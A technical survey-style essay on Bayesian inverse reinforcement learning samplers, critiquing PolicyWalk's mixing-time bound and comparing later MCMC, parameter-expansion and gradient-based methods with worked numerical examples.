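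Step 3 uses N for the number of observations, although N is the number of states. With m observations, the constant is β = 2αm·Rmax/(1 − γ). If the expert demonstrates ten decisions per state, β is ten times as large as in the paper. More data increase β and so weaken the guarantee, unless Rmax, the bound on the rewards, shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

Step 5 reaches the right value of L by a faulty argument. The paper divides the largest possible difference in f by O(1/N), which assumes that any two reward functions are at least that far apart. But the whole box is only O(1/N) wide, and neighbours on the grid may be much closer together. A correct argument is that changing every reward by at most h changes the value of any policy, and therefore Q*, by at most h/(1 − γ). This gives L = αm/(1 − γ), which is O(N) when m = N.

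With this value, L × Rmax equals β/2, and the lemma's bound simplifies to O(N²β²e^(2β) log(1/ε)). Apart from N² and the accuracy ε, the bound depends only on β.

### The size of the bound

For 100 states, 100 observations, γ = 0.9, α = 1 and Rmax = 0.01, β is 20, so the factor e^(2β) is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. This factor does not appear in O(N² log(1/ε)) because it stays constant as N grows, provided that Rmax shrinks in proportion. At a million steps per second, that many steps would take over 7,000 years, before multiplying by N² or β².

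This is an upper bound, so the chain may mix faster than it suggests. The two-state example from the previous section also has β = 20, since it has one observation and Rmax = 1. But its grid has only 121 points, and the most probable point is about six times as probable as the least. If all 121 were equally probable, the correlation between the chain's positions would fall by a factor of e about every 49 steps. The actual figure should be of the same order, so the bound is far too high for this example.

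### Rescaling the rewards

Ramachandran and Amir write that Rmax = O(1/N) is "not really a restriction", because one can multiply the mean reward by a constant after sampling. Multiplying a reward function by a positive constant scales all its Q-values equally and leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But the expert model depends on α times Q*, so if Rmax shrinks and α stays fixed, the modelled expert becomes more random and the likelihood flatter.

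Sampling with Rmax = 0.01 and α = 1 is equivalent to sampling with Rmax = 1 and α = 0.01, apart from the units of reward. When two actions differ by 1 in Q*, lowering α from 1 to 0.01 reduces the probability of choosing the better one from 0.73 to 0.5025.

Scaling the mean back up does not undo the effect of shrinking the box. In the two-state example with Rmax = 1, the posterior mean is about −0.16 for s1 and 0.16 for s2. Shrinking the box and the grid by a factor of 100, sampling with the same α, and multiplying the mean by 100 gives about −0.0018 and 0.0018. The optimal policy for the mean is still to go to s2, but with more states and conflicting observations the policy could change.

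The original posterior can be kept by raising α as Rmax falls. Only their product enters β, so this brings back the large constant that the small rewards were meant to avoid:

| States and observations | α | Rmax | β | e^(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.01 | 20 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 | 20 | 2 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.01 | 2,000 | about 10^1737 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 2,000 | about 10^1737 |
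| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 20,000 | about 10^17372 |

All rows use γ = 0.9. When α and the range of rewards stay fixed in the original units, β grows in proportion to the number of observations. If that number grows with N, as the proof assumes, the bound is exponential in N.

The guarantee becomes useful only when the demonstrations carry almost no information. With 100 observations, α = 1 and γ = 0.9, β falls to 1 only when Rmax is 0.0005. An expert with two actions then picks the better one at most 50.2 per cent of the time, and the 100 observations together could make one reward function at most about 2.5 times as probable as another.

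### The omitted sum over actions

Step 1 of the proof drops the normaliser, even though the normaliser is a sum over actions that depends on R. In the two-state example, dropping it changes the acceptance ratio for the last move from 0.910 to e^1.82, or about 6.2.

The omission also determines where the posterior peaks. Raising a state's reward never lowers any Q-value, so under the shortened formula with a uniform prior, the most probable reward function gives every state the maximum reward, whatever the expert did. Theorem 4, as printed, is about sampling from this posterior.

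The theorem survives the correction, although the 2007 paper does not show this and the following argument is a new derivation. With the sum included, the log-likelihood of one observation is

log p(a | s, R) = −log Σ_a' exp(α[Q*(s,a') − Q*(s,a)])

Two Q-values differ by at most 2Rmax/(1 − γ). If D is α times this limit and there are k actions, the probability of the observed action lies between e^(−D)/k and e^D/k, so its logarithm varies by at most 2D over the box. The log-likelihood of m observations therefore varies by at most 2mD, twice the β of the original proof.

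The lemma's second condition requires only a bound on how much f varies, so the linear function f_π is unnecessary. If f varies by at most B, no value of f is more than B below a weighted average of two others, and the condition holds with B in place of β. This at most doubles β. The Lipschitz constant also at most doubles, and the number of steps is still O(N² log(1/ε)) when m = N and Rmax = O(1/N). In the example with β = 20, the exponential factor could rise from e^40 to e^80, or about 6 × 10^34. With only two actions, the log-likelihood of an observation varies by at most D instead of 2D, and β does not increase.

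A target that varies this little can be sampled without a Markov chain. One can draw reward functions independently from the uniform prior and keep each with probability F(R)/C, where C is a known upper limit on F. Those kept are exact, independent draws from the posterior. If f lies between known limits that are β apart, each draw takes at most e^β attempts on average. For β = 20 that is about 5 × 10^8 attempts, far fewer than the theorem's bound and with no factor of N². PolicyWalk may still be much faster in practice, but Theorem 4 does not establish any advantage over this simple method.

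### Convexity and separate peaks

The lemma asks for a log posterior that is nearly concave, but Q* is convex in the reward. For a fixed policy, Q^π(s,a,R) is linear in R. Q* is the largest of these linear functions over all policies, and the maximum of linear functions is convex:

Q*(s,a,λR1 + (1 − λ)R2) ≤ λQ*(s,a,R1) + (1 − λ)Q*(s,a,R2)

The inequality holds because R1 and R2 can each have their own optimal policy, while the mixture must be evaluated under a single policy. In the two-state example, Q*(s1, switch) is 8.2 at rewards (1, −1) and 8 at (−1, 1), but 0 at the midpoint (0, 0), which is 8.1 below the average of the other two values. The lemma still applies because β = 20 exceeds this gap.

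When the sum over actions is included, the log-likelihood of an observation is αQ*(s,a) minus the logarithm of Σ exp(αQ*(s,a')). Both terms are convex, but their difference need not be concave, so the posterior can have several peaks even under a uniform prior.

For example, suppose an expert in state s0 can go to state c or state t. From c, the agent can choose to go to x or y. From t, it goes to one of them at random with equal probability. Once in x or y, it stays there forever. If the expert goes to c, the likelihood depends on

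Q*(s0, go to c) − Q*(s0, go to t) = γ[R(c) − R(t)] + γ²/(2(1 − γ)) × |R(x) − R(y)|

Being able to choose between x and y is valuable only if one is better than the other. The expert's action is therefore evidence that R(x) and R(y) differ, but it doesn't show which is higher. The posterior has one peak where R(x) is high and R(y) is low, and another where the reverse is true.

If γ = 0.9, α = 1, Rmax = 1 and R(c) = R(t), one observation has a likelihood of 0.9997 at either peak and 0.5 where R(x) = R(y). After twenty such observations, the points where R(x) = R(y) are about a million times less probable than the peaks. The chain can also move between the peaks by first raising R(c) to 1 and lowering R(t) to −1. The least probable point on that path is only about 21 times less probable than the peaks.

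If Rmax is 0.01 instead and α is still 1, the twenty observations make the peaks only 2.2 times as probable as the middle when R(c) = R(t). Small rewards make sampling easier here because they nearly remove the peaks.

### Later criticism and other mixing bounds

Theorem 4 has received little published criticism. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* objects that the bound does not apply to infinite state spaces and that, for finite ones, it grows with the square of the number of states, "rapidly becoming vacuous". I think the objection for finite spaces should focus on e^(2β) instead of N². For 1,000 states, N² is only a million, while e^(2β) is about 2 × 10^17 in the example with small rewards and vastly larger when the rewards are not small.

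Later bounds for other samplers do not remove this factor. *Escaping the Local Minima via Simulated Annealing* (Belloni, Liang and colleagues, 2015) analyses hit-and-run, which picks a random line through the current point and draws the next point from the target distribution restricted to that line. The bound applies to functions whose logarithm is everywhere within β/2 of a concave function. A log posterior that varies by at most β meets this condition because it is within β/2 of a constant function, which is concave. But the bound contains a factor of e^(6β), which is about 10^52 for β = 20. Each draw from a line also takes several evaluations of the posterior, and each evaluation requires planning.

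PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, as does Gibbs sampling, which redraws one coordinate from its distribution given the others. *A mixing time bound for Gibbs sampling from log-smooth log-concave distributions* (2024) proves a polynomial bound on the mixing time of Gibbs sampling. The bound requires strong log-concavity, meaning the log density curves downwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The posterior with two peaks does not meet this condition.

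Belloni and Chernozhukov (2007), in *On the Computational Complexity of MCMC-based Estimators in Large Samples*, did not assume log-concavity. With enough data, many posteriors resemble a Gaussian. They proved that when this happens, a Metropolis random walk that starts in the region holding most of the probability needs only polynomially many evaluations of the posterior. After burn-in, the number of evaluations in the leading cases is on the order of the square of the number of parameters.

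The proof also requires the limiting Gaussian to have bounded width in every direction, measured on a scale that shrinks as data accumulate. The reward posterior does not meet this condition, because adding a constant to every state's reward leaves the expert's choice probabilities unchanged. Fixing one state's reward removes that direction, but the result still does not apply if any other change to the reward leaves the observed choices equally likely.

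## 2007 to 2013: slow mixing, burn-in and the first repairs

The mixing theorem's upper limit on PolicyWalk's running time is far too high to predict how long a real chain needs. The way the walk moves gives a better estimate. PolicyWalk changes one reward at a time, by a fixed amount and in a random direction, so it covers distance slowly. In 2011 and 2012, three groups published samplers that move differently.

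### Diffusion and step size

Suppose a chain makes n moves of size δ, each up or down with equal probability. Most of the moves cancel out, and the average squared distance from the start is nδ². Travelling a distance L therefore takes about (L/δ)² moves. With N states, each reward receives only one proposal in N, so a reward crosses its range in about

N(L/δ)²

proposals. For 100 states, rewards between −10 and 10 (so L = 20) and δ = 0.1, this is 100 × 200², or 4 million. If every move went in the right direction, 20,000 would be enough.

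Where the posterior is flat, one effective draw takes about 1.6 million of these proposals, so 400 effective draws take about 650 million. At a thousand proposals per second, this takes seven and a half days. Halving δ quadruples the number of proposals and the running time.

Slow mixing is partly due to detailed balance, which makes a settled chain move from R to R' as often as it moves back. In a thesis on Markov chain Monte Carlo, Murray (2007) notes that such reversible moves often lead to slow motion resembling a random walk.

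Larger steps help only up to a point. The table shows this for a single reward with a Gaussian posterior, when a sampler proposes moving it up or down by δ. Movement is the average squared distance moved per proposal, in units of the posterior variance.

| δ, in standard deviations | Proposals accepted | Movement per proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96% | 0.0096 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.20 |
| 1 | 62% | 0.62 |
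| 2.4 | 23% | 1.33 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.00006% | 0.00006 |

The best step size is 2.4 standard deviations, although the chain rejects more than three quarters of such proposals. PolicyWalk cannot use it because its step size, δ, is also its grid spacing, and a grid that coarse has only one or two points in the region that holds most of the probability. A spacing of half a standard deviation represents a Gaussian well, but it reduces the movement per proposal to about a seventh of the best value.

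### Ridges, unvisited states and separate peaks

These figures treat each reward separately, but rewards in a posterior are usually correlated. In the two-state example, the likelihood depends only on R(s2) − R(s1). Suppose an observer records 400 of the expert's choices in s1, and the expert switches 200 times and stays 200 times. The posterior then forms a ridge, a long, narrow region of high probability centered on the diagonal where R(s1) = R(s2). The difference between the rewards has a standard deviation of about 0.11, but each reward alone can still be almost anywhere between −1 and 1.

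From (0, 0), raising both rewards by 1 leaves the likelihood unchanged, but raising only R(s1) by 1 divides it by about 10^17. PolicyWalk can't raise both at once, so it has to zigzag along the ridge in small steps. It accepts a step of 0.2 off the top of the ridge about one time in five. More data make this chain slower. Four times as many observations would halve the ridge's width, so the step would have to be half as long to keep the same acceptance rate, and the chain would need four times as many proposals to travel the ridge.

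Other ridges come from the structure of the problem. If the expert passes through two states in succession and has no choice of action in the first, then at γ = 0.9, raising the first state's reward by 0.9 and lowering the second's by 1 leaves the value of entering the pair unchanged.

A ridge also affects the diagnostics. In the two-state example, the optimal policy depends only on the difference between the rewards, so R-hat can be close to 1 for this difference and far above 1 for R(s1) in the same chains. Someone who wants only a policy could therefore stop before the individual rewards have converged.

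States that the expert never visits slow the chain for a different reason. Michini (2013), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Reward Learning from Demonstration*, reports that reward estimates far from any demonstration tend to "wander". Changing these rewards hardly affects the likelihood, so the chain accepts nearly every proposed change and the rewards drift across their whole range. With 225 states and the 11-value grid of the two-state example, the correlation between an unvisited state's reward and its starting value takes about 5,600 steps to fall by a factor of e.

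Burn-in can therefore end at different times for different rewards. In the example with 100 states and L = 20, suppose the likelihood is steep enough that the chain accepts every move towards the posterior's peak and rejects every move away from it. Half the proposals are towards the peak, so even the longest path there takes about 40,000 proposals. The rewards of unvisited states need millions of proposals, but a plot of the likelihood over time would level off after the first 40,000 and suggest that burn-in was over.

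Separate peaks are harder to detect. In the previous section's example with two equal peaks, suppose four chains each start near one of the peaks at random. All four start near the same peak with probability 1/8. If none crosses to the other peak during the run, R-hat will be close to 1 and the average reward will favour x over y, or y over x, without any evidence for that preference.

### Choosing the step size and burn-in

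Later samplers with continuous proposals can set the step size separately from any grid. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tunes it during the run. The sampler adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the weights of a few reward features, rescales the weights to unit length, and adjusts σ at step i by

Δσ = σ/√(i + 1) × (r − r*)

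where r is the acceptance rate so far and r* is the target rate. If σ = 0.5, r = 0.6, r* = 0.4 and i = 99, then Δσ is 0.01. Small steps have high acceptance rates, so σ should rise to 0.51. The paper describes the opposite, a step that shrinks when the acceptance rate is too high, which would push the rate further from its target. This is probably a slip in the description. The factor 1/√(i + 1) makes the adjustments smaller as the run goes on, so later draws come from a nearly fixed chain.

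Researchers often judge burn-in and mixing by eye. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) sampled a reward with 65 weights for 100,000 steps, using proposals with a standard deviation of 0.005. The absolute values of the weights summed to one, so they averaged about 0.015. The paper plots three randomly chosen weights over time and describes them as appearing to mix rapidly. Such plots can reveal drift, but three weights provide little evidence about ridges that involve the other 62.

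Samplers that use gradients need far fewer steps. *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discards 100 warm-up steps, which are also used to set the step size, and keeps 200 draws. It generally thins these to 50 to reduce autocorrelation. Thinning discards some information, but it is worthwhile when each draw kept needs a lot of computation later. Even if the 50 draws are independent, the standard error of a posterior mean is 14 per cent of the posterior standard deviation.

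A slow chain is not worth running for some purposes. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), which infers a reward from the state in which a robot finds its surroundings, tried a sampler resembling Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning and reduced its output to the posterior mean. In initial experiments the sampler was slower and noisier than the paper's gradient-based point estimate, and the researchers did not test it further.

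### 2011: redrawing every reward at once

The first alternative to small steps was to replace the whole reward function in each proposal. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, began with a joint prior over rewards and policies. They draw a reward function from one prior and then a policy from a second prior that depends on the reward. In their main model the expert follows the usual exponential formula, so the reward and the rationality coefficient α together determine the policy. A prior on α is then enough to define the prior on policies, and the posterior is

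p(R, α | D) ∝ p(D | R, α) p(R) p(α)

PolicyWalk needs a fixed α, whereas this model infers α from the demonstrations. The experiments used a uniform prior between 0 and 1 for each reward and an exponential prior with mean 1 for α.

Each step of the basic chain draws a new reward function and a new α from their priors, without regard to the current ones. The sampler then plans, computes the likelihood of the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects. Since the proposals come from the prior, the prior cancels in the Metropolis-Hastings rule and the acceptance probability is

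min{ 1, p(D | R̃, α̃) / p(D | R, α) }

An earlier draft of *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* computes this likelihood ratio. The algorithm in the final version also divides each likelihood by the prior density of the proposal, which would remove the prior from the target. With a uniform prior on rewards, the division changes only how the sampler treats α. It is unclear which version produced the results.

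A single accepted proposal can move this chain across the whole space, including from one peak to another, so the chain does not diffuse. But it very rarely accepts a proposal when there are many rewards to learn. If the demonstrations halve the plausible range of each of ten rewards, independently of the others, about one prior draw in 1,000 falls within all ten ranges. With 100 such rewards, about one draw in 10^30 falls within all the ranges.

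The second chain is a hybrid of Gibbs sampling and Metropolis-Hastings. It assumes that the expert received a reward of 0 or 1 after each action, with R as the probability of a 1, and it treats this unseen sequence as another unknown. Each step has two parts:

1. Draw a new reward function given the current imagined sequence of rewards, draw a new α from its prior, plan, and accept or reject by the likelihood of the actions.
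2. Draw a new imagined sequence given the reward function.

If the current sequence has three 1s in five visits to a state, the sampler draws the proposed reward for that state from a Beta(4, 3) distribution, with mean 4/7. For a state with 50 visits and a reward of 0.5, a typical proposal changes the reward by about 0.1. The imagined sequence has no data on unvisited states, so the sampler draws new rewards for them from the prior. These rewards can move across their whole range in one accepted move, whereas PolicyWalk needs many small steps.

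Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested both chains on random MDPs and random mazes, with 10,000 samples and a burn-in of 2,000 steps. They compared them with PolicyWalk, Ng and Russell's algorithm, and a game-theoretic method, averaging over 100 environments. They measured policy loss, as in the 2007 tests. The basic chain consistently had a lower loss than the expert, even when the expert was close to optimal. It could do better because the expert chose actions at random, with probabilities given by the exponential formula, while the learner always took the best action under its estimated reward. The hybrid chain's loss was usually between those of the expert and the basic chain. On average, the other methods did no better than the expert.

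They suggest that the hybrid did worse because it also had to estimate the sequence of rewards. But the expert's actions do not depend on that sequence, so averaging over it gives the same posterior as the basic model. If both chains had converged, they would have produced the same estimate. I think the gap between their estimates is evidence that at least one had not converged after 10,000 samples.

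The prior on α, an exponential distribution with mean 1, also limited both chains. The largest of 10,000 draws from it is typically about 9, while the graphs include experts with α as high as 20. The chains could still find a good policy for those experts, since that requires only ranking the actions correctly, but they could hardly have estimated α.

On Ramachandran's advice, they started PolicyWalk from the solution of Ng and Russell's algorithm, which it improved only slightly, though consistently. Other starting points, such as a draw from the prior, generally gave worse results, and restricting the chain to a grid did not help. They report that 10,000 samples were enough for PolicyWalk to converge, but a chain whose results still depend on its starting point has not converged. Starting all chains from the same solution also makes R-hat less useful.

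Slow mixing may not be the only explanation. Their acceptance rule for PolicyWalk omits the sum over actions, as the 2007 formula does. Even a chain that mixed perfectly would therefore have moved towards high rewards everywhere, and its policy could have been worse than its starting policy.

### 2012: concentrating on demonstrated states

Michini and How kept the one-reward steps but proposed more of them in states similar to those in the demonstrations. Michini gives the details in a chapter of the thesis. A kernel k(s,s') measures how similar two states are, and each state has a relevance between 0 and 1:

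ρ(s) = (1/Z) Σ_s' k(s,s')

The sum runs over the demonstrated states, and Z is the largest value of the sum for any state. In the experiments the kernel was

k(s,s') = exp( −‖s − s'‖² / 2σ² )

where ‖s − s'‖ is the distance between the two states on a grid map. To make a proposal, the sampler picks a state uniformly and keeps it with probability ρ(s), or else picks again. It then raises or lowers that state's reward by δ and plans by value iteration, starting from the previous solution. All rewards start at the prior's most probable value, because the chain will hardly change those with low relevance.

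The second modification is a cooling schedule, which raises the acceptance ratio to a power:

min{ 1, [p(R̃ | D) / p(R | D)]^(1/T_i) }, with 1/T_i = 25 + i/50

The power is 25 at the first step and 45 after 1,000 steps. With a power of 25, the chain accepts a move to a reward function half as probable as the current one about three times in 100 million, instead of half the time. This is equivalent to counting every demonstration 25 times and raising the prior to the 25th power.

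The two modifications affect the target distribution differently. The relevance function alone leaves the posterior unchanged, as long as every state has positive relevance. The probability of choosing a state doesn't depend on the current rewards, so a move and its reverse are equally likely and the q terms still cancel. If some states have zero relevance, their rewards stay at their initial values, and the chain samples the other rewards as though those values were known.

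Cooling changes the distribution that the chain targets. At a fixed temperature the chain would sample a sharpened posterior, proportional to p(R | D)^(1/T), but because the power keeps growing, the chain has no single distribution to converge to. Michini notes that this technique, simulated annealing, is normally used to find the maximum of a posterior, and describes its use here as trading exploration for exploitation of the peaks. With this schedule, the spread of the samples no longer measures uncertainty about the reward.

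The test used Room World, a 15 × 15 grid divided by walls into five rooms. The true reward was positive in the lower-left room, negative in part of the central room and zero elsewhere, and γ was 0.93. The expert gave 100 demonstrations of 50 steps each, all starting from the same cell. It took the optimal action with probability 0.95 and a random one otherwise. The prior had its highest peak at a reward of zero and smaller peaks at the lowest and highest values. The loss was the number of the 5,000 demonstrated actions that differed from the optimal policy for the current reward function, averaged over ten runs.

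| Sampler | Speed of convergence | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | about 600 steps | about 500 |
| With cooling | about 3 times faster | about 500 |
| With cooling and relevance | about 10 times faster | about half as much |

Even the true reward would have a loss of about 190, because the expert's random actions are wrong three times out of four. The chains with relevance therefore came fairly close to the best possible result. The chain with the narrow kernel (σ = 0.1) converged faster than the one with the wide kernel (σ = 1), but to a higher loss. Before dividing by Z, a single visit adds about 10^−22 to the relevance of an adjacent cell with the narrow kernel and 0.61 with the wide one, so in practice the narrow-kernel chain changes only the rewards of visited cells. Michini did not test relevance without cooling, so the results do not show how much each contributed to the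 final improvement.

They also do not measure mixing. Each run had 1,000 steps for 225 states, so PolicyWalk proposed a change to each reward about four times on average, which is too few for any chain to cover the posterior. The experiment shows that the modified chain finds a reward function that matches the expert's actions much sooner, which is useful to someone who only needs a good policy.

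Leaving distant rewards at zero can also discard evidence that an unmodified chain would use. At γ = 0.93, a reward 20 moves away still counts for 23 per cent of its full value, so an expert who never goes to a distant room provides some evidence that the room's reward is not very high.

### 2012: latent scores and parameter expansion

Both of these methods still plan at every step. Singh, Chopin and Whiteley (2012), in *Bayesian learning of noisy Markov decision processes*, avoided planning by sampling the optimal value function V directly. With state-only rewards, the reward follows from V in one step:

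R(s) = V(s) − γ max_a Σ_s' T(s,a,s') V(s')

In the two-state example with V = (5.8, 6), this gives R(s1) = 5.8 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.4 and R(s2) = 6 − 0.9 × 6 = 0.6, the rewards the worked example started with. The formula gives exactly one reward function for each V, without any search. ValueWalk later applied a similar idea to Q-values.

Their expert gives each action a a score,

w(a) = Σ_s' T(s,a,s') V(s') + ε(a)

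and takes the action with the highest score. The errors ε(a) are independent Gaussian draws with variance 1. If there are two actions and their expected next values differ by 1, the expert picks the better one with probability 0.76, close to the exponential formula's 0.73 for a Q* difference of 1 at α = 1. With more actions, the probability is an integral with no simple formula. The sampler avoids the integral by treating the scores as latent variables, meaning unknowns that it samples along with V. It alternates between two steps:

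1. For each observed choice, draw the scores of all actions given V, subject to the chosen action having the highest score.
2. Draw V given all the scores. This is an ordinary linear regression, in which the scores are the outcomes and the transition probabilities are the known inputs.

The second step redraws V, the values of all states, from a Gaussian distribution, so it can change correlated values together. But the scores and V are also strongly correlated. The sampler draws the scores around the current V, and a regression on those scores then gives a new V close to the old one, so the chain can still move slowly, in small random steps.

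The repair is called parameter expansion. Adding the same number to all of an observation's scores, or multiplying them by a positive number, never changes which action has the highest score. After the first step, the sampler stretches and shifts every score by two random numbers, z1 and z2:

w' = √z1 × (w + z2)

It then draws V, z1 and z2 jointly given the new scores w', and converts the scores back with w = w'/√z1 − z2. A single move can therefore shift or stretch the scores of all observations together with V. Each iteration draws only two extra numbers, so the added computation is small.

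Singh and colleagues tested the sampler on a problem with seven states and three actions. With 50 observed choices, the expanded chain gave a posterior mean of −8.4 for the value of the seventh state. Versions that used only the shift or only the stretch gave about the same value, though the shift helped more here. The plain chain gave −3.56 over the second half of its run and was still drifting, although it had started much closer to the right values.

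The three related chains agreed, which is good evidence that they had converged, and the plain chain's failure shows how slow mixing can be even with seven unknowns. Theory also supports the repair, since Hobert and Marchev proved in 2008 that parameter expansion never increases the long-run variance of an estimate. However, their proof assumes exact draws of the scores, whereas this sampler draws them with a Metropolis-Hastings step that accepts about 70 per cent of proposals in typical examples. Even the expanded chain ran for 1.5 million iterations, half of them burn-in, so the experiment does not show that a short run would be enough.

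For large problems, they replaced V with a weighted sum of a few features. Economists had already used this approach to estimate models of sequential choice without planning. Their example was Tetris on a board of 30 × 10 squares. The game has about 10^91 states, counting every combination of filled squares and falling block, but the model used only three features: the height of the highest filled square, the number of covered gaps, and the unevenness of neighbouring columns. The sampler ran for 500,000 iterations, of which the first 10,000 were burn-in. After learning from 100 moves by a simulated player, the program lasted at least 250 moves in 80 of 100 trials. The simulated player had not lost within 500 moves.

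In another experiment, a person had 10, 5, 3 or 1 seconds to place each of 100 blocks, and made 100, 72, 55 and 17 decisions in time, respectively. The posterior was narrower when it was based on more decisions.

The Tetris results concern imitation, and the model is less convenient for learning rewards. Its prior is on the value function V, so a belief such as "most rewards are zero" is hard to express. When V is a weighted sum of features, the reward derived from V also depends on how well such a sum can represent the true value function.

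### Dimension, correlation and planning

The samplers differ in which part of the cost they reduce.

| Sampler | What changes in one step | Planning | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | One reward, by δ | When the old policy fails | Reward posterior |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, basic | All rewards and α | Every step | Posterior over rewards and α |
| Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis, hybrid | All rewards, α and the imagined sequence | Every step | The same, plus the imagined sequence |
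| Michini and How | One reward, usually near the demonstrations | Every step | Sharpened posterior that keeps changing |
| Singh and colleagues | All values and scores | None | Posterior over values, with Gaussian errors |

Relevance reduces the number of dimensions that the chain explores, but leaves the remaining rewards almost fixed. It does not help with a ridge among the visited states, since the chain still changes one reward at a time. Drawing all rewards from the prior removes the correlation between successive proposals, but the acceptance rate falls rapidly as the number of dimensions grows. Parameter expansion deals with correlation directly, and sampling V removes planning. The number of dimensions is still N unless features replace the individual values. Langevin proposals, which follow the gradient of the posterior, were another way to change all rewards at once.

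Michini also restricted the possible rewards so that planning could be done in advance. A second method in the thesis divides the demonstrations into groups and explains each group by a subgoal, a single state with a positive reward. If subgoals can only be states that the expert visited, the program can plan once for each of these states and store the results. Gibbs sampling then assigns actions to subgoals without further planning. If the expert visited 60 different states, the program solves only 60 planning problems, however long the chain runs. Planning in advance is not feasible for PolicyWalk's grid, which has about 10^62 reward functions when there are 60 states and 11 possible values for each reward.

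## 2011 to 2026: gradient and Langevin proposals

PolicyWalk moves one reward a small step up or down at random, and the demonstrations only affect whether the chain accepts the move. The gradient of the log posterior gives the direction of change across all rewards that raises the posterior fastest. A sampler that has already planned for a reward function can compute this gradient by solving one more set of linear equations.

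### The gradient of the optimal Q-values

Suppose that π is the only optimal policy for a reward function R. A small enough change to R leaves π optimal, so Q* equals Q^π for all reward functions close to R. Since Q^π is linear in the rewards, it is easy to differentiate. If M is the inverse (I − γT^π)^(-1), then V^π = MR, and the Bellman equation for Q^π gives

∂Q*(s,a)/∂R(j) = 1[s = j] + γ Σ_s' T(s,a,s') M(s',j)

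where 1[s = j] is 1 if s and j are the same state and 0 otherwise. M(s',j) is the expected number of discounted visits to j from s'. The derivative is therefore the expected number of discounted visits to j by an agent that starts in s, takes action a and then follows π. If the agent expects 8.1 such visits, an extra 0.1 of reward in j is worth 0.81.

Neu and Szepesvári (2012) proved a more general result in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, first presented in 2007. Q* cannot change faster than some fixed rate as the reward changes, so it is differentiable everywhere except on a set with zero volume. Their gradient solves the Bellman equation for Q^π with the derivative of the reward in place of the reward. The reward's derivative with respect to R(j) is 1 in state j and 0 elsewhere, so the solution counts visits to j.

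Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the matrix formula as an approximation because it ignores the effect of the reward on the policy. They found it about as accurate as solving Neu and Szepesvári's equation by repeated updates. The two should agree, since the matrix formula is the exact solution of that equation. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the derivative with respect to a weight is the expected discounted total of that weight's feature.

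### The gradient of the log posterior

The denominator p(D) does not depend on R, so it drops out of the gradient of the log posterior:

∇log p(R | D) = ∇log p(R) + α Σ_i [ ∇Q*(s_i,a_i) − Σ_a' p(a' | s_i,R) ∇Q*(s_i,a') ]

The outer sum runs over the observed state-action pairs. The first term in the brackets counts the visits that follow the expert's action, and the second is the average count over the actions the modelled expert might have taken. Moving along the gradient raises the rewards of states the observed actions lead to more often than average and lowers the rewards of those they lead to less often.

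In the two-state example, the optimal policy at (0.4, 0.6) is to switch in s1 and stay in s2. An agent that switches in s1 expects one visit to s1 and nine discounted visits to s2, so the gradient of Q*(s1, switch) is (1, 9). An agent that first stays expects 1.9 and 8.1. The expert switched, which the model predicts with probability 0.545, so the gradient of the log-likelihood is

0.455 × [(1, 9) − (1.9, 8.1)] = (−0.41, 0.41)

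The uniform prior adds nothing inside the box. The gradient therefore points towards a lower reward for s1 and a higher one for s2.

The two components add up to zero because discounted visits always total 1/(1 − γ), whichever action comes first. The likelihood gradient therefore never moves the chain along the ridge described in the previous section, where all rewards rise equally.

Once the policy is known, computing the whole gradient takes little work. For each observation, the observed action has a weight of 1 − p(a_i | s_i,R), and every other action a' has a weight of −p(a' | s_i,R). The row vector c is the sum, over all observations and actions, of each action's weight times its row of transition probabilities from s_i. The gradient of the log-likelihood is then αγcM, which requires solving one set of N linear equations, however many demonstrations there are. Estimating the gradient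 by changing each reward slightly in turn would require solving up to N more planning problems.

### Kinks where the optimal policy changes

In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Choi and Kim gave another proof that Q* is differentiable almost everywhere. They divided reward space into the regions where each policy is optimal. Q* is linear inside each region, but its slope can jump at a boundary, where two policies are both optimal.

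In the two-state example, the boundary is where the two rewards are equal. When R(s1) rises above R(s2), the gradient of Q*(s1, switch) jumps from (1, 9) to (9.1, 0.9). The gradient of Q*(s1, stay) jumps by the same amount, so the difference between the two gradients remains (−0.9, 0.9) and the log posterior has no kink.

In the earlier example, where an agent can choose between x and y, the log-likelihood has a kink at R(x) = R(y) because it depends on |R(x) − R(y)|. When R(c) = R(t), its slope with respect to R(x) jumps from −2.03 to 2.03 per observation as R(x) rises past R(y). On either side, the gradient points away from the tie and towards the nearer peak, so it does not help a chain cross from one peak to the other.

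### 2011: following the gradient to the highest peak

Choi and Kim's 2011 method is an optimiser that follows the gradient up to a peak of the posterior, the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, and returns that single reward function. It stores each optimal policy it finds, along with the region of reward functions for which that policy is optimal. When a new reward function falls within a stored region, it reuses the policy and its gradient instead of planning again. This made the optimiser 1.5 to 4.2 times faster. PolicyWalk keeps only the latest policy, but a sampler could use the same store without changing its target distribution.

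They argue that the posterior mean can be a poor summary because it averages over many reward functions that contradict the demonstrations. Their example is a chain of five states in which the expert always heads right, towards the largest reward. The optimal policy for the posterior mean goes left in the first state, while the policy for the MAP estimate matches the expert's. However, as explained earlier, the optimal policy for the posterior mean has the highest expected value over the posterior, even if it disagrees with some of the expert's choices.

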